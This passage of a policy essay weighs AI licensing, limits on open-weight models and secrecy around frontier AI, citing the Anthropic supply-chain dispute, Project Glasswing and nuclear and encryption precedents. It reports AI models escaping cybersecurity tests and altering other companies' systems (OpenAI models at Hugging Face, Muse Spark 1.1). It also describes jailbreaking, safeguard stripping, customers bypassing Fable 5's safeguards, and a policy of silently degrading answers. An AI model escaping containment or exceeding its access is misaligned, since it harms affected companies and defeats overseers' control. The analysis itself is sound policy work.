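Officials who can withdraw a licence keep some of this power after granting it. By then the company has customers who depend on its model, so it will accept many demands to stay in business. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), the Commerce Department's letter ending the June controls listed Anthropic's commitments to look for and fix security risks in the two models, report malicious activity, and work with the government on standards and releases for future models. Through a short-lived order, the government thus gained commitments about models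 that Anthropic had not yet released.

### The supply chain designation

Another dispute between Anthropic and the US government is a better test of how officials use their discretion, because judges have examined the government's reasons. Anthropic's contract terms prohibited the use of its Claude models for mass domestic surveillance and for fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, insisted on being free to use the models for any lawful purpose. After negotiations broke down, it designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" under two separate statutes on 3 March 2026 (Tannenbaum 2026, *DoW And Anthropic Showdown Continues*). The government could have bought a different model, but it used a label historically reserved for foreign adversaries and told military contractors to cut their commercial ties with Anthropic.

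Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked one designation within weeks and ruled on 27 August that it was "illegal and baseless". Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026) reports that she found Anthropic's public criticism had been a substantial motive for the designation, and that an internal memorandum had raised the company's risk level because of its dealings with the press. She also found that the department had given Anthropic no notice or chance to respond, although the company could easily have corrected a basic misunderstanding of how its technology worked.

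The other designation stayed in force, and on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld it in a divided decision. The court held that a supplier can be a risk without hostile intent if its restrictions might limit functions the government considers necessary, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026). Anthropic has challenged this ruling too, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

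In their reply for the Knight Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan cite the designation as a worrying example of government control over AI. Their description fits Judge Lin's findings that officials used a national security power to punish a company for speaking publicly. Some officials would probably use licensing in the same way, and refusing a licence would stop all of a company's sales, including those unrelated to the government.

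But both the designation and the June export order happened in a country without a licensing law. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) points out that the government neither published nor explained the order at the time. The same article suggests that the Commerce Department may have no option except private orders to single companies unless the government is willing to consider broader AI safety rules. A licensing law could make officials publish their criteria, hear the company first and give reasons that a court can review quickly. It might then leave them less room for favouritism than they have now, provided it also limited their use of the older powers. Otherwise, the critics would be right to see it as an addition to those powers.

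### Many applications on few models

Kapoor and Narayanan warned that licensing, by reducing the number of developers, could leave many applications exposed to the same security flaw. Suppose each model has a 5 percent chance of developing a serious flaw each year. If ten models each support a tenth of a country's applications, and their flaws are independent, an average of 5 percent of applications are affected each year. The chance that all ten models develop flaws in the same year is about one in ten trillion. If one model supports every application, the average is the same, but each year there is a 5 percent chance that every hospital, bank and school using it has the same problem at once.

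The comparison makes the ten models look too safe because it treats their flaws as independent. Developers train on similar data with similar methods, and a trick that defeats one model's safeguards often works on others. According to Anthropic, the vulnerabilities that led to the June order were minor and common to other models. The comparison also understates the case for licensing if the tests work. A licensed model with a 1 percent chance of a serious flaw would cause less damage on average than ten untested ones, though a bad year for it would still be worse than a bad year for them. A country that cares most about avoiding everything failing at once might reasonably prefer the ten.

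A single government action can also cut off everyone who uses a model. In June, Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers because of one official letter. If few models were licensed, such customers would have fewer alternatives.

### Evidence from comparable rules

In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) studied how the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, affected competition among the outside vendors that supply websites with services such as advertising and visitor statistics. They tracked more than 27,000 leading websites. One week after enforcement began in May 2018, the sites' use of vendors for EU residents had fallen by 15 percent. The sites were more likely to drop small vendors than large ones, so concentration among the vendors rose by 17 percent, mainly because Google and Facebook gained market share. Both effects had faded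 by the end of 2018, except among advertising vendors, the group that regulators watched most closely.

Another study found larger losses among small products. Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, used data on 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. They estimate that the GDPR drove out about a third of available apps and that new app releases fell by half in the following quarters.

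The GDPR is not a licensing law, and it applies to small firms as well as large ones, so these numbers are weak evidence about the effects of a licence that only the biggest AI developers need. But the first study suggests how even an exemption like the one in Illinois could fail. The websites chose which vendors to drop, and they may have seen the small ones as a legal risk. A hospital choosing between a licensed model and an exempt one might likewise pick the licensed one because that choice is easier to defend if something goes wrong. It is encouraging that the effect faded, but the exception is less encouraging, because regulators would presumably watch AI licences closely for as long as the licences existed.

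Approval of medical devices is closer to AI licensing, because a company cannot sell a new high-risk device in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved it. Stern (2017), in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, compared the first device of each new type with later ones. Approval took 34 percent longer (about 7.2 months) for the first devices, which she estimates added at least 7 percent to the total cost of bringing such a device to market. Novel technology explained little of the difference. Approval times fell considerably once the FDA had published objective guidelines for a type of device. Small firms were also less likely to introduce the first device of a type, perhaps because they could less easily afford the delay.

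This is good evidence that vague standards burden applicants and that publishing them helps. Its implications for concentration in AI are less clear. Large companies make the most capable models, so they would be the pioneers who wait while officials work out what to ask for. Smaller developers who reached the same level a year later could follow the published guidelines, so licensing might slow the leaders more than their followers. But a type of heart valve can stay on the market for many years, while AI models change so fast that guidelines might be out of date before the second applicant could use them. In that case every applicant would be a pioneer, and the small ones would suffer most.

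### Concentration without licensing

AI development is already concentrated, and critics of licensing give good reasons to expect it to become more so. Howard describes a feedback loop in which companies with full access to a powerful model use it to build the next one faster than their rivals can. He adds that Google has more data than anyone else and designs its own chips, which run in its own data centres. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Kapoor and Narayanan expected a few large companies to profit greatly from generative AI whether or not governments restricted it. A supporter of licensing can use the same points to argue that most of the concentration would happen without licensing.

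Only the concentration that licensing adds counts against it. A common measure of concentration, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, adds up the squares of the firms' market shares in percent, so a monopoly scores 10,000. If four AI companies would have had 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of the market without licensing, the index is 3,000. If licensing drives out the smallest and the others divide its customers in proportion to their size, the index rises by about 580 points, to about 3,580.

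But market shares don't measure everything the critics fear. A licensing law that keeps out the company with 10 percent also removes the chance that the company will invent something and overtake the leader five years later. This year's index would not show that loss. The index also doesn't measure the power of officials. An agency that can withdraw the licences of the three remaining companies has gained power over all of them, even if their market shares never change.

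## What would limits on open weights cost, and what would they prevent?

A business that does not want to depend on one of the few large AI companies can download an open model and run it on its own computers. A limit on open weights would take some of these models away, so it could strengthen the large companies even if it added no paperwork for their rivals. Supporters of a limit worry about what criminals and terrorists could do with the same models.

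### Why nobody can take published weights back

Once thousands of people have copied a model's weights, the developer can ask them to delete their copies but can't force them to. It also can't fix flaws in those copies that are discovered later, because they run without any connection to the developer.

Safeguards are hard to enforce for the same reason. A company that sells access to a closed model can filter requests and answers on its own servers, but someone who runs a downloaded copy can leave the filters out. The company also trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, but this training only adjusts the weights, and anyone who has the weights can adjust them again. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on governing open models, warns of such retraining and of jailbreaking, which means wording a request so that the model no longer refuses it. MacCarthy (2026) writes in *US Government's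 AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that removing the safeguards takes only minutes in some cases.

Some open models have few safeguards to remove. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. It helped with hacking tasks without refusing, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

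MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, doesn't think this excuses open models from safety rules. He points out that people can also strip safeguards from closed models by fine-tuning them, or get around the safeguards through distillation, training another model on the closed model's outputs. He is right, but a company that offers fine-tuning can check what its customers are doing and stop them, and nobody can do that with an open model on a private computer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, hopes new training methods will make open models safer. In a statement on the company's website, he cites its research with AE Studio on modular training as one promising approach.

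### What people do with open models

Many developers already rely on open models, especially Chinese ones. Chinese models handle about 61 percent of the text that passes through OpenRouter, a service that sends developers' requests to the models they choose, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. OpenRouter's customers probably shop around more than most businesses do, so their habits may not be typical. People have downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models more than a billion times. When the start-up accelerator Y Combinator surveyed founders in its network, nearly half of those who answered used open models in their products, according to the Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea*. A letter against restrictions cited the survey, which doesn't show how many of these founders could afford to switch to a closed model.

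Open models also give their users privacy and independence. A hospital can analyse patient records without sending them to another company, and researchers can repeat an experiment on exactly the same model years later. Nobody can switch off or recall a downloaded model, which makes it dependable but also dangerous. In June, when the US government was cutting foreigners off from Anthropic's newest models, President Macron warned at the G7 summit that the ability to switch models off would damage both the economies that build on American AI and the companies that sell it.

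Security teams can use open models too. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, but their safeguards interfered because the records contained real attack code. It then ran the Chinese open model GLM-5.2 on its own hardware instead. Uren (2026) reports in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that the company said it worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a job that would usually take days.

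This is good evidence that open models can help defenders, but it doesn't prove that defenders need them. AI companies could give verified security teams a closed model with fewer restrictions. Even then, Hugging Face would have had to send sensitive data to an outside company, and it needed help immediately.

### How much danger do open weights add?

The marginal risk of open weights is the harm people could do with them beyond what they could already do without them, using sources such as textbooks and search engines. In 2024 Kapoor, Narayanan and other researchers proposed a framework for assessing this risk. An analyst first names a specific threat, such as criminals breaking into a hospital's computers. She works out how serious the threat would be without open models and how well existing defences cope with it. Then she looks for evidence that open models make the threat worse, asks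 how hard it would be to defend against the extra danger, and states her assumptions so that others can check them.

The estimated risk of releasing an open model depends heavily on what the model is compared with. A regulator deciding whether to allow a new release should compare it with the open models that attackers already have and the closed ones they can misuse. By that comparison, a new open model that is no better than last year's adds almost no risk. But the comparison can mislead if every developer makes it in turn. Suppose the expected damage from cyberattacks rises by 10 percent with each of ten successive releases. Each developer can truthfully call its own contribution small, but together the releases raise the expected damage to about 2.6 times its original level. Governments therefore also need to measure the increase from a fixed starting point.

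There are good measurements of what models can do in cyberattacks. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 performed significantly below the newest closed models. On a test using 41 security flaws in the part of Chrome that runs code from websites, the leading American models averaged 76.2 percent, and Kimi K3 was far behind them. But it did better than GLM-5.2, as The Decoder reported, so its release gave attackers something they could not already download. The resulting real-world damage is harder to estimate, because a laboratory test has no security team trying to stop the attack.

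The evidence about biology in this debate is weaker. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI asked a Chinese open model with its safeguards removed how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and it answered. MacCarthy cites this to illustrate the danger. The exchange shows that the safeguards were gone, but not that the answer was correct, that it went beyond what a good library offers, or that a beginner could have followed it in a laboratory. A better test would give one group of beginners an open model and another group only the internet, and compare how far each got with harmless laboratory tasks requiring similar skills.

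Weak evidence of risk is a reason to test models and does not prove that they are safe. Amodei fears that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a pandemic virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while defending against it would take years even in the best case. He presents this as a worry that testing should settle. If he is right, one open release could add a very large risk even if most earlier releases added none.

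### What do a few months buy?

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, estimates that the best open models have been four months behind the best closed ones on average since January 2026. On its index of general ability, the average gap was about as large as the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports a lag of 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

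Other estimates of the gap are longer. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in May 2026 and GLM-5.2 about six months behind in July, according to the National Law Review. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public benchmarks with private ones and concluded that the public ones underestimate the gap by almost a factor of two.

Defenders already have this head start without any limit on open weights. A limit would help only if it made the head start longer, which would require delaying the best open models, and those are currently Chinese. If the United States stopped American companies from publishing weights and China changed nothing, attackers would get their next open model just as soon.

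Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that a delay of a few months could justify nonproliferation. But AISI warns that the shrinking lag between frontier and open-weight models leaves defenders less time to prepare for new kinds of attack, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. That warning makes sense only if a few extra months are useful to defenders.

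The usefulness of limits on open weights depends on how long the defence takes. Suppose a closed model can find a new kind of software flaw, and an open model can do the same four months later. If software companies and their customers need six months to find and repair such flaws, they are exposed for two months. A limit that delayed the open model by three more months would remove that exposure. Suppose instead that the new skill helps people make a virus, and the country needs three years to build vaccine factories. The same limit would shorten the exposure only from 32 months to 29.

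Even a delay that is short compared with the time needed to build a defence might save many lives. As an invented example, if each exposed month carried a 1 in 10,000 chance of a pandemic that killed 10 million people, avoiding three such months would save 3,000 lives on average. This calculation assumes that attackers can't get the same help from a closed model in the meantime, and that somebody is building the factories. If nobody is, the country will be just as unprepared when the delay ends.

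Governments might also be able to lengthen the lag without limiting open weights. Amodei thinks Chinese developers stay within a few months of American ones partly by distilling American models on an industrial scale, and he wants governments to deter this. But Dean Ball, by then at OpenAI, didn't think distillation could explain Kimi K3's performance, and the AI researcher Nathan Lambert also considers its importance overstated, as Uren reported. If they are right, deterring distillation would gain less time than Amodei hopes.

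### How could a ban work, and where would it leak?

In *Where the Weight Lies*, Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) ask what a ban on open models would look like and whether anyone could implement it. The answer depends on where the government tries to stop the model between the developer and the user.

Limits on open weights work best before publication, when no copies are in circulation, but a government can only stop developers its laws can reach. After publication, the United States could order Hugging Face to take the weights down and cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft not to run the model for their customers. MacCarthy argues that this would drive dangerous models underground and make them unattractive to ordinary companies and users. He compares it to banning guns, which he thinks has greatly improved public safety even though some criminals stay armed.

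Comparing open weights to guns makes a ban on weights look easier than it is. Someone has to manufacture and smuggle every illegal gun, but a single surviving copy of a file can supply the whole world. Cloud companies could partly enforce a ban, because the largest models need more computing power than most people own. But a criminal group with its own hardware, or an account with a foreign cloud company, would get around their controls.

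A ban on corporate use would be easier to enforce, since large companies employ lawyers to keep them within the law. But it would do little for safety because, as Amodei points out, attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. The US government could impose such a ban through the Entity List, which restricts American companies' dealings with the foreign organisations on it. The Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese AI laboratories in 2025, which would in effect have stopped American companies from using their models without a licence, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026).

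Modified models would make even this ban hard to apply. The Atlantic Council asks what would happen to a Chinese model that an American start-up had improved, or to a modified version hosted in Europe. If the ban covered modified models, companies would have to trace where every model came from. If it didn't, they could evade it with a little retraining. Many companies would face this problem, because China's Qwen models are the basis of roughly 40 percent of new modified models on Hugging Face, according to the National Law Review.

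A government that wanted to restrict only the dangerous open models would also need a way to identify them. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI covered models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. Gupta and Reddie (2026) argue in *The LLM Mirage* that such thresholds measure the wrong thing. The Ukrainian military, for example, uses models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models, on modest hardware. A rule based on computing power would miss these and might cover a huge model that was no use as a weapon. Their objection is weaker for the cyber skills that AISI measures, because the models that hack best in its tests are also among the most capable general-purpose models.

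MacCarthy acknowledges that the largest gap in such limits is abroad. He proposes that the United States and China cooperate against dangerous models as they already do against child pornography networks and online scams. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still work after developers have lost control of published weights, but only at the right chokepoints. Amodei would choose chips, because China has limited capacity to make its own and a developer without chips can't train a leading model. An article in Just Security is more doubtful about controls in general. It accepts that they may gain time, but questions whether they can determine who leads in AI when developers on every continent share and adapt open models.

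### Are weights speech?

In the United States, a ban might also violate the First Amendment's protection of speech, though lawyers disagree about whether it covers weights. Rozenshtein (2024) argues in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that programmers use source code to explain ideas to each other, while weights work mainly as instructions for a machine. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* similarly concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights.

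An opposing article in Lawfare argues that language models are models of expressive activity and have a strong claim to count as speech themselves. A court that accepted this could apply strict scrutiny, under which the government must show that a law serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary. Preventing a pandemic would surely count as a compelling interest, but a ban on all open weights would probably restrict more speech than necessary, because it would also cover thousands of harmless models. A ban on one model that had failed a test for biological weapons would be much more likely to survive.

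Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question unsettled but still recommends First Amendment protections in any licensing scheme for weights. The Supreme Court set a precedent in 1965, when it required film censors to decide quickly and defend any refusal promptly in court. Similar rules for AI would make it harder for officials to stall an application from a developer they disliked. The government would also have to explain in court why a model was dangerous, which might be difficult without revealing how to misuse it.

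### Who wants what?

In July 2026, American officials threatened Chinese AI companies with sanctions and placement on the Entity List, accusing Moonshot of large-scale distillation. Much of the industry responded with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), published on Microsoft's website and signed by more than 200 companies and other organisations. The signatories argue that open models strengthen competition and give customers more control. They admit that nobody can control weights after release and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse", but consider a ban the wrong response. In their view, relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, and defenders need models comparable to those attackers use.

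Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, led the effort. Anthropic was the only leading AI developer that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). OpenAI and Google signed, although they mostly sell closed models. Two days before the letter's date, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had described OpenAI as an opponent of open models and pointed out that closed developers would benefit if governments scrutinised open ones more closely. The signatories have interests too. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, as Shivam notes in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*. Anyone who discounts Amodei's warnings because Anthropic sells closed models should discount Huang's reassurances for a similar reason.

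Amodei replied that Anthropic had never advocated banning open models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He agreed with the letter about competition and customer control. But he thought broad access was at least as likely to help attackers as defenders, and he called for mandatory safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

Both sides oppose a blanket ban, but a mandatory test could still lead to a narrower one. The test achieves little unless somebody can stop the release of a model that fails. MacCarthy wants to ban models that fail. The signatories ask governments to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models, which doesn't rule out a restriction once a test has found a serious danger.

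The Trump administration seems to have gone in the other direction. MacCarthy wrote in August that its voluntary review apparently excludes open models, whether American or Chinese, partly because of the industry's campaign. Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 could therefore go unreviewed, because Meta plans to publish its weights. The previous version, the closed model Muse Spark 1.1, got out onto the internet during a cybersecurity test and altered another company's systems. It would make more sense to test a model more carefully before publication if its developer can't withdraw it afterwards.

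The exclusion does not stop the government from testing open models on its own initiative. CAISI helped assess Kimi K3 before Moonshot was due to publish the weights. But the American government had no direct power to stop publication in China.

### China's draft controls

The Chinese government may soon use such a power itself. In October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI-related technologies. According to Shivam, who cites the South China Morning Post, the criteria for models include 10^26 training operations, two trillion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) and a place in the world's top ten on relevant leaderboards. Biden's order used the same figure for training operations. The ranking criterion is unusual because it is relative, so a model could fall out of the top ten when competitors released better ones, even though it was no less dangerous than before.

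The draft is narrower than a ban. The commerce ministry said that foreigners could still use certain Chinese AI services through websites, apps and APIs. Weights that developers have already published would reportedly be exempt. The ministry also promised to clear open-source technologies as soon as a developer files the paperwork, but Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, said it was unclear what this would mean in practice. The public consultation runs until 15 November, and which transfers need approval will depend on the final rules. In *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, Thorbecke says she thinks Beijing is showing that it can shut off the supply of open models without doing so.

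If China did stop releasing open models, an American limit would be more effective, because attackers would have to wait longer for a new one. It would also be more expensive, because start-ups that could otherwise have switched to a Chinese model would have to pay for a closed one or keep using an old download. The worst combination for the United States would be a ban only on corporate use while China kept publishing, because American businesses would lose the models and attackers would still have them.

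### Which costs are documented?

No country appears to have banned open weights, so the harms of a ban can only be predicted. The documented facts are about how people use open models today, such as the downloads of Qwen and Hugging Face's investigation of the attack on its systems. Under a ban, these users would lose whatever they could not replace. They might lose little at first, since they could keep the models they had already downloaded, but they would lose more as those models fell further behind.

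Open models are much cheaper to run, so a ban would almost certainly increase costs for many of the start-ups that use them. The signatories' warning that restrictions could drive innovation overseas is plausible but much harder to check, and it depends on what other governments do.

The benefits of limiting open weights are also predictions. Testers have documented that open models can help with hacking and that people can remove the models' safeguards, but nobody has shown how many attacks a limit would prevent. A limit on American developers alone would probably prevent very few attacks as long as the best open models come from China. If both countries stopped dangerous models before publication, they could prevent many more.

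## What do secrecy and restricted access cost?

A developer that keeps its weights private still has to decide who may use the model and how much to tell others about it. It might give the strongest version only to selected customers. A government might classify AI research, control its publication, or gather all development into one secret project. Each arrangement changes who has the knowledge and who can check how they use it.

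### Seven months of Project Glasswing

Anthropic began Project Glasswing with about 50 partners and committed $100 million in usage credits to them and other participants. According to its May 2026 progress report, *Project Glasswing*, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent people from doing severe harm with such a model.

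Within about a month, the partners had found more than ten thousand flaws that they rated high or critical. Mozilla found 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Anthropic model. This is the best evidence for the project because Mozilla also fixed all 271.

The results for open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, are much weaker. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 of these projects itself and had found 37,966 possible flaws by 2 November, according to its public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). Reviewers had checked 6,376 of them and confirmed 94 percent of those. Anthropic had reported 5,087 findings, many of them unchecked, to maintainers, who had patched 629.

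*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck counted only 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger of findings. Garrity had already found a similar mismatch between the dashboard and the ledger in September. By either count, most of the reported flaws remain open. But neither count includes the repairs partners made to their own code, so 217 is a poor measure of the whole project.

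Maintainers have too little time to deal with all the reports, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool cURL, received 45 reports and had analysed 34 of them by early November. He found that 19 weren't vulnerabilities and confirmed six as low-severity vulnerabilities. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared ratings for findings that both Claude and the maintainers had assessed. Claude rated 91.5 percent of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 percent.

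If Anthropic had released Mythos to everyone, maintainers would probably have received even more reports, and attackers would have had the model too. But holding findings back also wastes work. Garrity found 18 flaws that somebody had patched before Anthropic reported them. Partners had also asked for confidentiality terms, which initially limited what they could share about their findings. Anthropic loosened the terms in May, according to ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws*.

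### Who can check the company?

Under Glasswing, the partners learn about flaws in their own software and Anthropic learns what its strongest model can do, while small firms and independent researchers learn much less. The security expert Bruce Schneier objected that outsiders had to take Anthropic's data on trust. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated attacks, but this doesn't settle the dispute, because carrying out an attack is a different task from finding flaws in code.

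The ledger gives outsiders a limited way to check Anthropic later. For each secret finding, Anthropic publishes a hash, a short string of characters computed from the text of the finding. Once Anthropic publishes the text, anyone can recompute the hash and see whether the text has changed. A match shows that Anthropic had the finding when it posted the hash, but not that the flaw was serious.

Critics also suspect that alarming announcements are marketing. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, compares the launch to OpenAI's 2019 decision to withhold GPT-2 for fear of disinformation and spam. People later adjusted to much stronger models. That is a reason to doubt such announcements, but the comparison is imperfect because GPT-2 could not find thousands of security flaws.

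The restriction on Mythos has also lasted. In June, Anthropic released Fable 5, the same underlying model as Mythos 5 with safeguards that limit its use in risky areas. In November, the company was still reserving the newest Mythos for vetted organisations, although it says security teams and life scientists can apply. OpenAI treats GPT-6 Astra similarly. Axios reported in September that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber functions.

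Giving the public a safeguarded copy of a model works only if the safeguards hold. Amazon and five other companies bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and gained access to the full cyber abilities of the stronger model, Mythos 5, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. When the government began to relax the export controls that followed, it first cleared Mythos 5 for a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers, Fortune (2026) reported. Fable 5 stayed unavailable for a few more days. Officials cleared Mythos 5 first, despite its having fewer safeguards, because they trusted its users.

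### Howard's rule for the leading lab

Howard would restrict the developer instead. In a thread that Willison (2026) quoted on 10 June, he proposed that the lab with the top-ranked model agree not to use it for frontier AI work, while everyone else has access to it. He argued that the frontier would then stop advancing "by definition" and that nobody would gain a dangerous advantage in power.

He accused Anthropic of doing the opposite, by using its best model for its own research and promising to sabotage others who tried to do the same. He was probably referring to a policy that let Anthropic silently make a model's answers worse when a user seemed to be training a competing system. Andy Konwinski also criticised the policy in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*. Anthropic reversed it after researchers complained.

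Howard argues that a company that has the best model and wants to slow down self-improving AI should start by limiting itself. He does not share that goal.

But the frontier could still advance under Howard's rule. Suppose the leading lab's model scores 100 on some index of ability and a rival's scores 95. The rival may use the leader's model in its research, and with that help it builds a model that scores 105. The rival must now stop using its best model for research, but the old leader may use it to catch up. The lead keeps changing hands as models improve, so the rule would do more to spread power than to slow development.

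It would also be hard to enforce, because a lab could keep its best model unreleased and unranked. If "everyone else" got Mythos without safeguards, attackers would get the hacking skills that Anthropic is trying to keep from them. A safeguarded version would avoid this, but Anthropic would still decide what others could do.

### Encryption and the bomb

In the early 1990s the US government treated strong encryption as a weapon, and companies needed a licence to export it. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Officials readily allowed exports with 40-bit keys, which have about 1.1 trillion possible values. An intelligence agency could try them all, but so could others. In 1995 the French computer scientist Damien Doligez broke one in eight days with computers at his workplace.

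The controls slowed the spread of strong encryption in ordinary products, which probably kept some foreign messages readable for a few more years. The public does not know how many crimes or attacks this prevented. The controls could not keep the mathematics secret, because researchers had already published it. Foreign customers got weak security, and American companies had to maintain separate versions of their products or sell everyone the weak version. In 2015, long after the government had relaxed the rules, researchers showed that attackers could trick many websites and browsers into using export-grade encryption, which some software still supported.

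The Knight Institute essay recounts that the government also proposed requiring encryption products to include a back door for officials. Once most of the restrictions were gone, strong encryption became the basis of online shopping and banking. Officials had been weighing their ability to read messages against harm to an industry that barely existed, so they were likely to underestimate that harm.

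Since the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, US law has treated information about the design of nuclear weapons as "born secret", meaning that it is secret from the moment someone creates it unless the government decides otherwise. A physicist who worked out a bomb design on her own could not legally publish it, even if she had never seen a government document. In 1979 a judge temporarily blocked the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information, so no higher court decided whether the doctrine is constitutional.

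It is hard to tell how much proliferation this secrecy prevented, because governments also controlled uranium and plutonium. In the 1960s an American weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists without access to weapons secrets to design a bomb, and they produced a credible design within about three years. The shortage of material probably did more than secrecy to stop countries from building a first bomb, though secrecy probably mattered more for protecting advanced designs.

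Secrecy also protected officials. In a 1947 memorandum, the Atomic Energy Commission told staff to classify documents about human experiments if their release might provoke a bad public reaction or lawsuits. Cleared officials and a congressional committee could still oversee the programme, but patients and independent doctors could not object to experiments they had never heard about.

A general system of classified AI research would have more in common with the encryption controls, because the main techniques are already public and many countries can use them. Narrow secrets do less harm. For example, software companies normally give each other 90 days to repair a flaw before anyone publishes it. The public loses little by waiting, and everyone can examine the flaw afterwards.

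### One Western project?

Some plans for governing AI would merge Western work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, into one project. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson guess that this would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, but they are very unsure.

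The risk of theft is one of the best arguments for a merger. Suppose there are five projects, and each year a foreign agency has a 10 percent chance of stealing the weights from each one. If the chances are independent, the chance that at least one project loses its weights in a given year is 41 percent. A single project with the same security would have a 10 percent chance. To match that, each of the five would have to reduce its risk to about 2 percent. The single project could also use the government's best security.

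Hadshar and Davidson agree that a merged project's weights would be harder to steal, but they expect foreign agencies to try harder and start sooner. In the example, merging would still help if the extra effort tripled the risk to 30 percent, but not if it raised the risk fivefold, to 50 percent. They also think the government could provide strong security for several projects or make companies pay for it.

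The other main argument is that merging the projects would reduce racing. A company that fears being overtaken may cut back its safety tests, and each additional project is another chance for somebody to build a misaligned system. A merged project would have no Western competitor. Combining the companies' computing power might also put it far enough ahead of China to pause when AI was about to surpass human abilities.

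This plan could fail if China merged its own projects or blockaded Taiwan, or if a single project turned out slower and less inventive than competing ones. Politicians who had created the project to beat China would also find it hard to justify a pause. Competition has some safety benefits too, since rival companies examine each other's systems and publish safety research to look responsible.

A secret project would leave cleared staff and officials knowing more and nearly everyone else knowing less. The public might also lose access to advanced AI, because no competitor would push the project to sell its services. No rival Western lab would have the expertise to expose wrongdoing, and the government would be supervising a project it partly ran.

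Hadshar and Davidson suggest limiting such a project to initial training and safety tests, and letting private companies adapt and sell models nearly as good as its best one. They also suggest making the project's capabilities and risk analyses widely transparent, which would be hard to reconcile with secrecy. But the project could later drop these limits if the government let it, whereas a company with competitors has to keep selling to survive.

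Hadshar and Davidson's conclusion also depends on their estimate that the risk of doom from misalignment is below 10 percent. Someone who put it at 50 percent could accept everything they say about power and still want a merger, if it made misalignment much less likely. They acknowledge that such risks could outweigh their worries about power, but they doubt it and have not modelled the comparison.

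An international project would at least let other governments check the one that hosted it. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explores that idea, but Forethought calls most of the series work in progress and does not plan to continue it.

### Can outsiders still do safety research?

Secrecy could also slow work on the danger it is meant to reduce. In his 2023 essay, Howard pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic justify building powerful models partly by arguing that nobody can properly understand the risks without access to the best ones. If they are right, keeping those models inside a few companies leaves only their staff able to do the deepest safety research. Konwinski wants more researchers outside the companies to study advanced AI because he takes the risks of cyberattacks and biological weapons seriously.

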